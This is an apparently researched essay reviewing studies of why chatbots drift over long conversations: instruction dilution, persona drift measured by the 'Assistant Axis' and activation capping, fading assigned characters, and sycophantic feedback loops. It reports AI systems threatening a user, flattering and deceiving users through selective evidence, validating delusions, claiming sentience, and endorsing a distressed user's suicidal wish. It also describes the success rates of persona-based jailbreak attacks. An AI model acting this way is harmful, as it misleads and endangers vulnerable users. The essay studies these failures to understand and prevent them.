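### Repeating the instructions

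If an instruction loses influence because it is far back in the context, repeating it should help, and it usually does. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, reports that models comply much less well as the list of requirements grows, but that repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often brings compliance back to 90–100%. The model can therefore still follow the instruction.

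The gains are smaller in longer conversations. Leins and colleagues compared several kinds of reminder, each shown to the model for only one reply. A short note telling it to remember its persona slowed the later decline by 22–27%, and repeating the full description slowed it by 35–38%. The effect faded quickly, as it would in the recurrence. When the full description was repeated on a fixed schedule, ratings rose by an average of 0.8 points if a reminder came after the last rating and fell by 5.2 if none did, though the 5.2-point fall includes the steep early drop.

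In the best method, a separate model compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start and wrote a specific correction, for example to show more restlessness. This slowed the decline by 87%, but that figure may overstate the benefit because the corrections used the same list of symptoms as the ratings.

Reminders had mixed effects in *Drift No More?*. In the customer conversations, they reduced average drift by 6–12%, and another language model rated the replies as closer to the customer's goal. In the rewriting task, the estimated final level of drift fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B version. Dongre and colleagues nevertheless describe the shift as consistently downward.

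Laban and Hayashi had the user repeat all the earlier facts at every turn. This raised GPT-4o's score only from 59.1 to 65.3, compared with 93.0 when it received the whole task at once. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes a system that supplies the user's instructions again with each message, but even this system can still fail to follow them. In the paper's worked example, the user asks for every reply to start with the letter "r". The system fails at turn 4 but succeeds at turn 10, while an ordinary chatbot fails at both.

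Reminding the model of an instruction helps most when the model has just stopped using it, and less when the conversation also contains wrong answers or rule violations for the model to copy.

### What this can explain about safeguards

Dilution and copying together are a good explanation for why the language-school chatbot slides into English. Dilution is harder to apply to a chatbot that stops protecting a suicidal user. Trained safeguards are part of the model rather than text in the context, so later text can't push them further back.

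Some safety rules are in the system prompt, though. A homework app's system prompt might include a rule to give the school counsellor's number to any pupil who mentions self-harm, and the chatbot could become less likely to follow it as the conversation grows. Dilution may also have contributed to Bing Chat's behaviour if, as Willison guessed, Microsoft relied heavily on written instructions to control it. But Bing Chat threatened Marvin von Hagen in its reply to a single message, before a long conversation could have weakened its instructions.

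Dilution could also weaken a trained safeguard by making the model give less attention to the facts that should trigger it. Suppose a user writes at turn 3 that she wants to die, and at turn 150 asks how many of her tablets would be dangerous. The second message might look like a routine safety question. A model that gives little attention to turn 3 may answer it, even though it would have responded correctly if the two messages had come together. This is one possible explanation for OpenAI's hotline example.

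This explanation does not fit the case of a man who says again at turn 120 that he has stopped taking his heart tablets, because everything the chatbot needs is in his latest message. Nor does it fit the case of Allan Brooks, who kept asking ChatGPT directly whether his discoveries were real. In Robinette and colleagues' experiment, some instructions are labelled "alignment", such as never using the words "bomb", "gun" or "knife", but these too are rules given in the conversation rather than trained safeguards.

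Researchers could compare trained and written rules by training one copy of a model never to recommend drug doses and giving another copy the same rule in its system prompt. They would then put both through the same long, harmless conversation and ask for a dose at the end. If dilution is the cause, the copy with the written rule should fail more often as the conversation grows, while the trained copy's failure rate should stay the same.

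Copying may matter more for safeguards than dilution does. In Salmani and Lewis's long conversations, the model's context often included its own earlier unsafe replies. If models copy their earlier safety violations as readily as they copy their earlier failures to use bullet points, one unsafe reply could make another more likely, even when the user's dangerous request is clearly visible.

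## Third explanation: the model drifts out of its assistant character

Some researchers think post-training teaches a model to write the lines of a polite, careful assistant, and that some conversations gradually lead it to write the lines of a different character. This could explain why a chatbot responds cautiously when a man first says he has stopped taking his heart tablets, but congratulates him when he says it again. Dilution can't explain that change. In these researchers' view, the model could still produce the careful answer, but it is no longer playing a character who would give it.

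### One model, many characters

According to Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, a model has no default personality before post-training, because it imitates the author of whatever text it receives. Post-training then makes it play one character all the time, typically a friendly and mild-mannered one. Researchers call this character the Assistant.

The idea was circulating within days of Kevin Roose's conversation with Bing Chat. *You've never talked to a language model*, a blog post of 19 February 2023, argued that the model is an author and that Sydney and ChatGPT are its fictional characters. It therefore concluded that believing in the person at the other end of the chat makes as much sense as believing that Hamlet is real.

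The essay *the void* (nostalgebraist, 2025) argues that developers described the Assistant very thinly. They wanted it to be helpful and harmless and left most of the rest blank, so models fill in the blanks from their training text, including what people have written about chatbots. A commenter on the essay compared this to co-writing a dialogue in which you play an alien. Your notes cover its planet and climate but not how it reacts to teasing, so you make something up and then build on it. If this account is right, a model will improvise a good deal when a user spends hours on subjects that post-training barely touched.

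*The Persona Selection Model*, by three Anthropic researchers (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), is the fullest statement of this view. It collects the evidence for the idea, which it says isn't new. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to express a desire to harm people. Writing insecure code and wanting to harm people have little in common except that the same sort of person might do both. Claude has also written about "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar. While running a vending machine business, it told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. Anthropic is unlikely to have trained it to say that, but it could easily have learned to from the human characters in its training text.

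Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the theory covers. Some mistakes, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, don't resemble those of any plausible character. The researchers attribute these to the model's limited ability, much as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water will write a chemist who gets it wrong.

The theory suggests that small cues could add up over a long conversation and change a chatbot's behaviour. Suppose that post-training makes the Assistant 1,000 times more likely than a devoted companion to be the one replying. If every turn then adds text that is twice as likely in a conversation with the companion as in one with the Assistant, the odds in the Assistant's favour halve each turn. They are about 31 to 1 after five turns and roughly even after ten. After fifteen, they are 33 to 1 in favour of the companion. The user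 would notice little for most of the conversation and then see a rapid change. Turns that suit the Assistant better would push the odds back up. The example is simplified, since a real model doesn't choose between two labelled characters and may not weigh the text this neatly.

One objection, raised by a commenter in the discussion of *the void*, is that stories about dangerous AI in the training text can't matter much because post-training outweighs whatever they suggest about the character. The same argument would apply to cues in a conversation. If the starting odds were a trillion to one, the fifteen turns above would barely change them. Another commenter replied that many different characters would behave well during training, so training doesn't select between them. A developer who tests only five turns couldn't distinguish a character who always protects a suicidal user from one who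 does so only for the first fifty turns.

### Finding the Assistant inside a model

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the assistant character in the model's internal workings. As a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers can record and change these numbers in open models, and Lu and colleagues studied three: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

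They began with 275 roles, including reviewer, bard, ghost and swarm. They wrote five system prompts for each role and asked the model 240 questions under each prompt, such as how it viewed people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A second language model judged whether each answer showed the role, and the researchers discarded those that didn't. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers, which gave each role an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. A role that the model sometimes played fully and sometimes only in part got two arrows. They also averaged the activations from answers that the model gave as itself.

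In all three models, the role arrows differed most along a direction that ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The models' ordinary answers lay almost at the consultants' end of this direction, but nearer the middle of the other main directions.

Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as the model's average activations for ordinary answers minus its average activations for the roles. Each reply's position on this axis is a single number, which is higher when the model's activations more closely resemble those of the Assistant.

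To test whether the axis affects behaviour, the researchers shifted the models' activations along it. When told that it was a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model. After a shift away from the Assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. After a larger shift, it called itself C-17 and wrote a prayer to the god of the code. Gemma and Llama also produced mystical, poetic text when shifted far enough.

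The axis seems to exist before post-training. Lu and colleagues asked versions of Gemma and Llama that had only learned to predict text to complete sentences such as "My job is to". When they pushed these versions along the axis towards the Assistant, the speaker was more often a therapist or consultant and less often someone with a religious calling. So post-training seems to have built the Assistant largely from helpful human characters that the model could already write, as Marks and colleagues would expect.

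### Which conversations move the model

To study drift, Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user. The four subjects were coding, writing, therapy-like talk about emotional problems, and philosophical discussion of AI. For each subject, the researchers invented five users and gave each user 20 topics, which made 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The chatbot had no system prompt, so any drift could not be a failure to follow a written persona.

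In coding and writing, the three models moved slightly but stayed within the Assistant's usual range. In the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, all three ended much further from the Assistant, whether GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2 played the user. Users caused drift when they disclosed something painful, asked for writing in a particular voice, or pressed the model to describe its inner experience. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept the model from drifting.

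None of these users was trying to break the chatbot's rules, so the result is more relevant to ordinary conversations than Salmani and Lewis's experiment with hostile users. Roose's conversation with Bing Chat also combined feelings with questions about the chatbot's nature. But language models simulated all the users, and the three chatbots were not among the most capable of their time and did not write out their reasoning before answering. Current products may drift less.

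A model can also move away from the Assistant without doing any harm, as it should when writing a poem in the voice of a grieving sailor. In these conversations, Lu and colleagues measured the model's position but not the safety of its replies, so they needed a second experiment to connect the two.

In that experiment, they combined the 275 role prompts with ten harmless questions to produce 2,750 opening turns at different positions on the axis. They followed each one with 440 harmful questions, asked separately, and counted how often the model gave a harmful answer. The correlation between the position of the opening reply and the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for about 15–27% of the variation in that rate. Models near the Assistant end of the axis very rarely gave harmful answers.

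Much of the remaining variation depended on which character the model had become. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Moving away from the Assistant therefore makes harm possible but not certain. These openings were also only one turn long, and the model reached its position because it was explicitly told to play a role. The experiment can't show whether a model that reaches the same position slowly, while comforting someone, is equally dangerous.

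### Two conversations that went wrong

Lu and colleagues' case studies are closer to the conversations that worry the public. In one, a user tells Qwen that it is more than pattern matching. Qwen hedges at first, but the user keeps pushing and Qwen's position on the axis falls. When the user mentions that relatives are worried, Qwen replies, "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real". ChatGPT gave Allan Brooks much the same reassurance when he told it about his brother's concern.

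In another conversation, a simulated user in distress becomes attached to Llama. Llama first describes itself as a tool for answering questions, and later claims that it has never interacted with anyone like this user. Its position falls slowly throughout. Near the end, the user writes about wanting to leave the world behind, and Llama endorses the idea instead of treating the message as an emergency.

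In both conversations, the replies got worse as the model's position fell. This doesn't show that one caused the other, because the users' messages were also becoming more extreme. Lu and colleagues could test this by changing the model's position while keeping the users' messages the same.

### Activation capping

They did so with a method called activation capping. It checks the model's position on the Assistant Axis at every token and raises it to a fixed minimum if it is too low:

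*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0).

Here *h* is the list of activations at one layer, *v* is the axis scaled to length 1, and *τ* is the minimum. The position, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩, comes from multiplying the matching numbers in *h* and *v* and adding the results.

Suppose there are only two activations, with *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and a minimum of *τ* = 1. If *h* = (2, 1), the position is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. This is above the minimum, so the second part of the formula is zero and nothing changes. If *h* = (1, −0.5), the position is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is 0.8 too low. The formula adds 0.8 × *v*, which gives (1.48, 0.14) and raises the position to 1. The activations change only in the direction of the axis, so they should keep most of what they encode about the subject of the conversation.

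Lu and colleagues set *τ* near the Assistant's average position, so capping also nudges many ordinary replies. They capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful replies fell by nearly 60%, with no measured loss of ability on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They had tried many combinations of layers and minimums and picked the best on these same tests, so the trade-off might be a little worse on new ones.

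The 60% figure comes from persona-based attacks, which try to make a model drop its Assistant character all at once. Without capping, these attacks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. If an attack worked 80% of the time, a 60% reduction would still leave it working 32% of the time. Lu and colleagues did not measure a comparable rate for conversations that go wrong gradually.

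The evidence for gradual drift comes from the case studies. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping on, Qwen no longer encouraged the user's theory about its consciousness, and Llama recognised the signs of distress and gently suggested contact with other people. The researchers don't claim that these were the best possible replies, but they were clearly better than the originals. Because the user's messages were identical, the improvement must have come from the change inside the model.

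This is good evidence that a model's position on the axis can affect how it treats a vulnerable user. It is weaker evidence that drift caused the original failure, because pushing a model towards a careful character might improve a bad reply whatever its cause. The replays also reused the user's later messages, which were written in response to the original, worse replies. If the chatbot had gently redirected the user at turn 3, the user might have written something different at turn 4.

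### Assigned characters fade into the Assistant

When an operator has told a model to play another character, the model usually drifts back toward the Assistant over a long conversation. This is the opposite of what one might expect if post-training holds the model only loosely to the Assistant.

*Persistent Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models the roles of eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The conversations ran for more than 100 turns, longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat. In some, the user interviewed the character about its life and tastes. In others, the user made ordinary requests, such as a recipe for shortbread or a plan for four days in Lyon. In a form of replay test, the researchers cut each conversation off at different points and added test questions.

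The characters faded in both kinds of conversation. In-character consistency, knowledge and style all fell faster when the user made ordinary requests. The models' scores on a personality questionnaire moved away from the character's and towards those of the same model with no assigned role. Larger models lost less of the character than smaller ones but still lost some.

The models also became safer by one measure, refusing more harmful questions as the conversation went on. At the start, models playing a role answered such questions more often than the same models did with no role. When Gemma 3 27B played Lestat, it at first gave an in-character answer to a question about hurting someone, but after 102 turns it refused. In the interviews, the models also began to refuse harmless questions. For example, Gemma, playing another role, would no longer help to stage a massacre for a television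 show.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that as the conversation grows, it dilutes the description of the character until the model's strong existing habits take over. This combines the second explanation with the third, because dilution removes the assigned character and training determines which character replaces it.

Styles can fade in the same way. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, wrote system prompts for a sarcastic adviser and a cold, machine-like one. They ran 100 scripts of 100 user messages each on three models, once with each prompt and once with no special prompt, which produced 90,000 replies. A language model scored the replies on seven-point scales for qualities such as inappropriateness and empathy. The table gives the average distance between each style and the same model's default, early and late in the conversations.

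| Model | Sarcastic, early | Sarcastic, late | Cold, early | Cold, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 2.71 | 1.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 2.97 | 2.51 |

DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini lost more than half their sarcasm, while Gemini kept nearly all of it. The cold style softened in all three. Both styles moved towards the default style faster in conversations about finance, medicine and mental health than in those about entertainment.

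The set-up may have encouraged this. The scripts were fixed, so the user kept asking for advice without reacting to an insult. A real person might have argued back or played along, and either could have kept the sarcasm going. The software also used a sliding window that dropped older text from long chats, which may have removed some of the sarcastic replies that the model would otherwise have copied.

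A return to the default character isn't always an improvement. Reani and colleagues point out that the models became warmer and more humanlike against their instructions, and that someone asking about money or medicine may have good reasons to want a neutral, impersonal adviser. If the Raines' lawyers are right to blame GPT-4o's design, a model could stay in its default character and still fail a suicidal user.

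### When models talk to each other

Conversations between two chatbots can show where a model tends to drift when no human is adding new material. Anthropic reported in 2025 that two copies of Claude Opus 4 usually began with philosophy, moved on to thanking each other, and ended in exchanges made up largely of symbols. Researchers call such an endpoint an attractor, a state that a system settles into from many different starting points. This one became known as the "spiritual bliss" attractor, and it appeared in more than 90% of the conversations between copies.

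In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for attractors in other models. They set up 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, some between two copies of one model and some between different models. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracted the average for the topic so that the remaining numbers reflected how a model debated more than the topic itself.

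Conversations between copies of the same model tended to end in similar ways, whatever the topic. Copies of Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself. Copies of Nvidia's Nemotron mostly agreed with each other even though the researchers had put them on opposite sides, while copies of Grok 4.1 rarely agreed.

Part of the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. For each model, Ko and Geiping divide the average squared distance between its final replies and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own final replies. All eight models score above 1, between 1.50 and 4.08, which they interpret as separation. But the average squared distance between two groups equals the spread of the first, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centres. The score therefore can't be below 1, and two groups that overlapped perfectly would score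 2. Four of the eight models score below 2. Better evidence comes from the repeated debates, in which selected models ended in similar places each time, and from a version without assigned sides, in which the models still moved apart.

When different models debated, they usually influenced each other. Their final replies were 23.6% closer together, on average, than when each model had debated a copy of itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way towards its partner's usual endpoint, while Claude Haiku moved only about a quarter of the way. Partners of Claude Haiku commented more on the conversation itself, and partners of GPT-4o mini became more flattering. A model's character in a long conversation therefore depends partly on who it is talking to, though debates between chatbots are a poor guide to how a model behaves with a person.

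### Can one theory explain both directions?

Over a long conversation, a model can drift out of its assistant character and start talking like a mystic. It can also drift the other way, as when a model playing a vampire starts to sound like the assistant. A theory that explained only one of these changes would be of limited use.

The odds in the earlier example could explain drift in both directions. A description of Lestat in the system prompt raises the odds of a vampire once. A hundred questions about shortbread and Lyon then lower them again, because people rarely ask vampires such questions. A user who talks about grief, or who insists that the chatbot is conscious, lowers the odds of the Assistant with each turn.

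Several results fit this account. Models kept their assigned characters longer in interviews, where the questions suited those characters, than during ordinary tasks. Coding requests, which suit the Assistant, kept Lu and colleagues' models in that character. One of their conversations opened with a persona-based attack. Ordinary requests for explanations then brought Qwen back to the Assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful question in half of the reruns.

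Other results are harder to explain this way. Characters also faded in the interviews, where almost every question invited the model to stay in role. Robinette and colleagues had found that models tend to copy their earlier behaviour, yet sarcasm faded in two models whose context was full of their own sarcastic replies. Something other than the user's requests also seems to pull models towards the default. The odds can't simply add up over a whole conversation either, because Lu and colleagues found that a model's position depended mostly on the latest user message.

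The spiritual bliss attractor is the hardest case for this theory. Both speakers were Claude and neither had another role to play, yet they ended up writing things a helpful assistant normally wouldn't. A defender of the theory could say that two assistants thanking each other doesn't resemble an assistant at work, so the text favoured other characters. That may be true, but a defender could give a similar explanation for any outcome. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring a model's position on the Assistant Axis instead of guessing which character the text suggests. They could start one copy of a model as the Assistant and another as Lestat, then send both the same hundred messages about grief. If both ended at the same position, the conversation would be determining the character. If they stayed apart, the starting character would still matter after a hundred turns.

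In Brooks's case, ChatGPT may not have left its default character at all, since it flattered him from early on. OpenAI could check by building an Assistant Axis for GPT-4o, running Brooks's transcript through the model and recording the model's position on the axis at each reply. A steady fall would support persona drift. If the position hardly changed, the problem would be the character OpenAI had trained.

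Commenters on *the void* disagreed about where such flattery comes from. One blamed reinforcement learning, because people reward replies that agree with them. Another cited studies that found sycophancy in models before reinforcement learning and little increase afterwards. A third accepted those findings for older models but argued that in 2024 developers began optimising much harder for users' approval, and pointed to OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o. If the third commenter is right, training that ties a model more tightly to its default character would have made ChatGPT more consistent but no more willing to tell Brooks he was wrong.

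## Fourth explanation: user and chatbot reinforce each other

A chatbot that stays in its usual character can still do harm in a long conversation if that character agrees too readily. When the chatbot agrees with a user's idea, the agreement influences the user's next message and, because it stays in the context, the chatbot's later replies. The next exchange therefore starts from a slightly stronger version of the idea.

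Suppose a gardener tells a chatbot that his tomatoes grew better near the radio, and wonders whether the music helped. The chatbot replies that he may have noticed something real. He asks which music works best, and it suggests slow classical pieces. Then he asks whether the right frequency could replace fertiliser. No reply goes much further than the message before it, but within a few turns they are planning an invention based on one good crop. Starting a new chat would clear the context, but the gardener would still believe that music helps his tomatoes grow.

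### Why the chatbot agrees

Researchers usually attribute sycophancy to people's ratings of replies during post-training. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) points out that people like information that supports what they already believe, so their ratings can teach a model to validate users whether or not the users are right.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that a wish for approval explains less of chatbots' agreement with users than is usually thought. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models exam questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a claim in favour of a wrong option. The models often switched to the wrong answer, whoever made the claim. A claim from the user swayed them more than one from a neutral third party, but a claim from an apparently reliable source, such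 as an expert, swayed them far more. It made little difference whether the models expected their answers to be seen by the user or only by an independent grader. If they had agreed only to please the user, they should have stopped when they expected only the grader to see their answers.

If Shapira and colleagues are right, a sycophantic model is usefully revising its answer in light of new information, but giving too much weight to what the user says. That would make sycophancy harder to remove without also making the model worse at revising its answers. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a reliable source, Opus adopted it only 27% of the time and Sonnet 98%, so the less sycophantic model was also less likely to revise its answer when it should have.

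These were short exchanges with one added claim. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested how models' answers change as text builds up. They asked models questions about moral dilemmas and safety, had each model debate another for ten rounds, then asked the same questions again. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its answers after a debate, and 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it with facts. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the figures were 24.9% and 27.2%.

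The models' stated beliefs changed mostly in the first few rounds, but their actions, such as which tool they used for a task, kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

Models also changed their answers when nobody was arguing with them. After reading up to 80,000 words of political writing, they changed between 6.7% and 27.2% of their answers to survey questions, depending on the model. When Geng and colleagues hid the sentences most relevant to each question, the shift did not consistently shrink. They suspect that a text's general slant matters more than any particular fact in it. If so, a hundred turns of excited talk about a discovery could make a model more credulous, even without any new argument for it.

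Some of the changes may have been due to chance, since a model can give different answers to the same question. Others were for the better. Claude often refused the harmful requests in the safety questions, and this could persuade its partner that they were harmful.

### What the user brings

Users also help keep the loop going, through what Dohnány and colleagues list as confirmation bias, a liking for comforting conclusions, and the habit of treating a fluent machine as a person. We can usually judge how good a friend's evidence is partly by how certain they sound, but a chatbot can sound equally certain whether it is right or wrong.

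They expect the danger to be greatest for people with certain mental health conditions. People with psychosis tend to form firm beliefs on little evidence, and someone with social anxiety may prefer a chatbot because it will never reject them. Isolated users also have fewer people to tell them that an idea is wrong. Two of the researchers report seeing similar patterns in British clinics among patients with emerging psychosis or mania.

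The paper's title refers to *folie à deux*, an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share. To test the idea, the researchers ran 300 ten-turn conversations between copies of GPT-4o-mini. One copy played a worker who suspected that colleagues had deliberately left them out of lunch, and the other played the chatbot. The more paranoid one side's message was, the more paranoid the other's next message tended to be. However, the researchers had told the chatbot to play one of six characters, including one that reinforced paranoia. The simulation shows that two copies of a model can reinforce each other's suspicions, but not that a person would respond the same way. The researchers call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

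*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that in a true *folie à deux*, a psychotic person passes a delusion to someone who isn't psychotic, and a chatbot has no psychosis to pass on. This objection applies more to the name than to the mechanism, since a chatbot's messages can strengthen a belief even if the chatbot believes nothing. The paper's more serious objection is that nobody knows the diagnoses of most people in the reported cases, so some may have been ill already and might have developed delusions without a chatbot.

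### A user who reasons perfectly

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether a delusional spiral needs a vulnerable user at all. They simulated one who has no biases and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to respond to evidence. In their example, she wants to know whether vaccines are safe. They are, but she starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

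1. She states an opinion. If she currently thinks there is a 70% chance that vaccines are dangerous, she says so with a probability of 70%.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the wrong way.
3. The chatbot reports one of them. With probability *π*, it is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully.
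4. She updates her belief on the assumption that the chatbot always picks at random and tells the truth.

A report of danger is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe, so each one multiplies her odds that they are dangerous by 1.5. One report raises her confidence that vaccines are dangerous from 50% to 60%, a second to 69% and a third to 77%. She passes 99% once she has heard 12 more reports of danger than of safety, because her odds are then 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1.

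Her growing confidence also changes what she says. At 50% she is equally likely to voice either opinion, but after five reports of danger she is at 88% and will nearly always say that vaccines are dangerous. A fully sycophantic chatbot confirms whatever she says, so her belief tends to keep moving in the direction it first moved. It can still reverse early on, but with these numbers she ends up convinced of the first opinion she states about three times in four. With an impartial chatbot, about 60 of 100 reports would support safety and 40 would support danger, giving her odds of more than 3,000 to 1 in favour of the truth.

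Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of *π* and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. The rate rose with *π* and reached 50% when the chatbot was always sycophantic. They also simulated a chatbot that made up claims at random instead of tailoring them to the user's opinion. It misled her less often than the sycophantic one at every level of *π* above zero, so agreeing with her did harm beyond that of the false claims.

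The simulated chatbot follows the same rule in round 100 as in round 1, so its conversations can grow steadily more delusional even though the chatbot doesn't change. The same may have happened in Allan Brooks's conversations.

### Misleading someone with the truth

One possible remedy is to stop the chatbot from making things up. Chandra and colleagues tested a version that reports only true evidence but still chooses the piece that best supports the user's opinion. It caused fewer spirals, but more than an impartial chatbot did.

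Suppose the user says that vaccines are dangerous. Each of the two true pieces of evidence has a 40% chance of pointing that way, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6² = 64%. The chatbot can therefore support her false belief with a fact 64% of the time, compared with 40% if it picked at random. It might mention a child's severe allergic reaction and leave out a large study that found no link between vaccines and autism. She assumes the fact was picked at random from the evidence, so her confidence tends to grow for as long as she keeps voicing the false belief. With ten facts to choose from, which is far fewer than most real subjects offer, the chatbot could support her 99% of the time.

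The truth still has an advantage. If she says that vaccines are safe, the chatbot can find a supporting fact 84% of the time.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) tested a similar idea on 557 people. They had to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, while a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 showed them more examples.

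| How the chatbot chose examples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without special instructions, the chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm the participant's guess. Its examples all fitted the rule, so it misled people through its choice of examples rather than by saying anything false. Flattery seems to have mattered less. In a fifth group, Batista and Griffiths told the chatbot to make participants feel intelligent and correct, and 11.8% of those participants found the rule.

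The ordinary chatbot raised people's confidence by only about five points. It mainly kept them from seeing examples that would have made them doubt their guess. The experiment took about five minutes and participants had no stake in the answer, so it is evidence about how selected examples mislead people, but not about how delusions form.

### What the simulation leaves out

The "ideal" user is wrongly certain that the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues therefore simulated another user who knows that it may be sycophantic, and who estimates how sycophantic it is while she learns about vaccines. She spiralled much less often. Moderate sycophancy still made her spiral more often, but when *π* was high she noticed and stopped trusting the replies. The chatbot that reported only true facts misled her more often than the one that invented facts, probably because selective reporting is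 harder to spot than invention.

The risk to this user has to be small when averaged across all the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Someone who weighs evidence correctly is wrong at most about 1% of the time when she is 99% sure, so she can become that sure of the falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations. That could still affect many people, but the frequent spirals in the main simulation depend on a user who suspects nothing.

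The simulated chatbot may also be too sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues estimated *π* at 50–70% for leading models, based on a test with medical and mathematical questions. According to Batista and Griffiths, models in that test changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases.

Real users differ from the simulated one in ways that could raise or lower the risk. They lose sleep and grow fond of the chatbot, but they can also ask a doctor or a skeptical relative. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) adds the user's biases and love of flattery to the mathematical model. The user's opinion can then settle in either of two states, one of them delusional, and may switch between them. The original simulation also has only one yes-or-no question, whereas Allan Brooks's beliefs grew from a remark about pi to include a personal energy shield. Its chatbot responds only to the user's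 latest opinion, so it has no tendency to stay consistent with its earlier replies.

### Nineteen people's conversations

The largest study of real spirals is *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, by Jared Moore and colleagues. They collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them members of a support group. They kept only logs that showed signs of delusion, so the data can't show how common such conversations are. GPT-4o was the model for 81% of the messages where they could identify one.

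The messages came from 4,761 conversations with a median length of 14 messages, or about seven turns. The longest had 5,067 messages. Even these users mostly had short conversations, and a belief could develop across hundreds of them. One person exchanged 121,415 messages in 984 conversations.

Moore and colleagues drew up 28 codes, or labels for things a message might contain, such as a suicidal thought or a chatbot's claim to be conscious. They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to classify which codes applied to each message, given the three messages before it. The researchers checked 560 of these classifications by hand. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Gemini's agreement with the majority of human raters was 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the raters themselves.

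That average hides a tendency to overcount. In the half of the check that used randomly chosen messages, Gemini applied a code 49 times and the human majority only 25 times. Some codes were much more reliable than others:

| Code | Share of that speaker's messages | Gemini's labels that humans confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
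| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User expresses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

The paper reports signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages in one place and more than 70% in another. Both figures are probably too high, since they rely partly on the two least reliable codes in the table. They also count restating what someone has said, which is a normal part of careful listening. Without a matching set of ordinary conversations, nobody can tell how unusual the figures are. The chatbots' claims to be sentient are more striking, because they appear in about a fifth of messages and the human raters nearly always agreed with the label.

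After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative point. After a chatbot claimed to be sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that such messages could be either a cause or a result of heavy use. The comparison also doesn't adjust for differences between users, so a few people who both expressed romantic interest and had long conversations could explain much of the extra length.

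The user's and the chatbot's romantic messages also tended to come close together. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as average to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. A loop would produce this pattern. But the average covers all the logs, including chats about work or mathematics, so a comparison with other messages in the same conversation would better test whether the user's declaration prompted the chatbot's.

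### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

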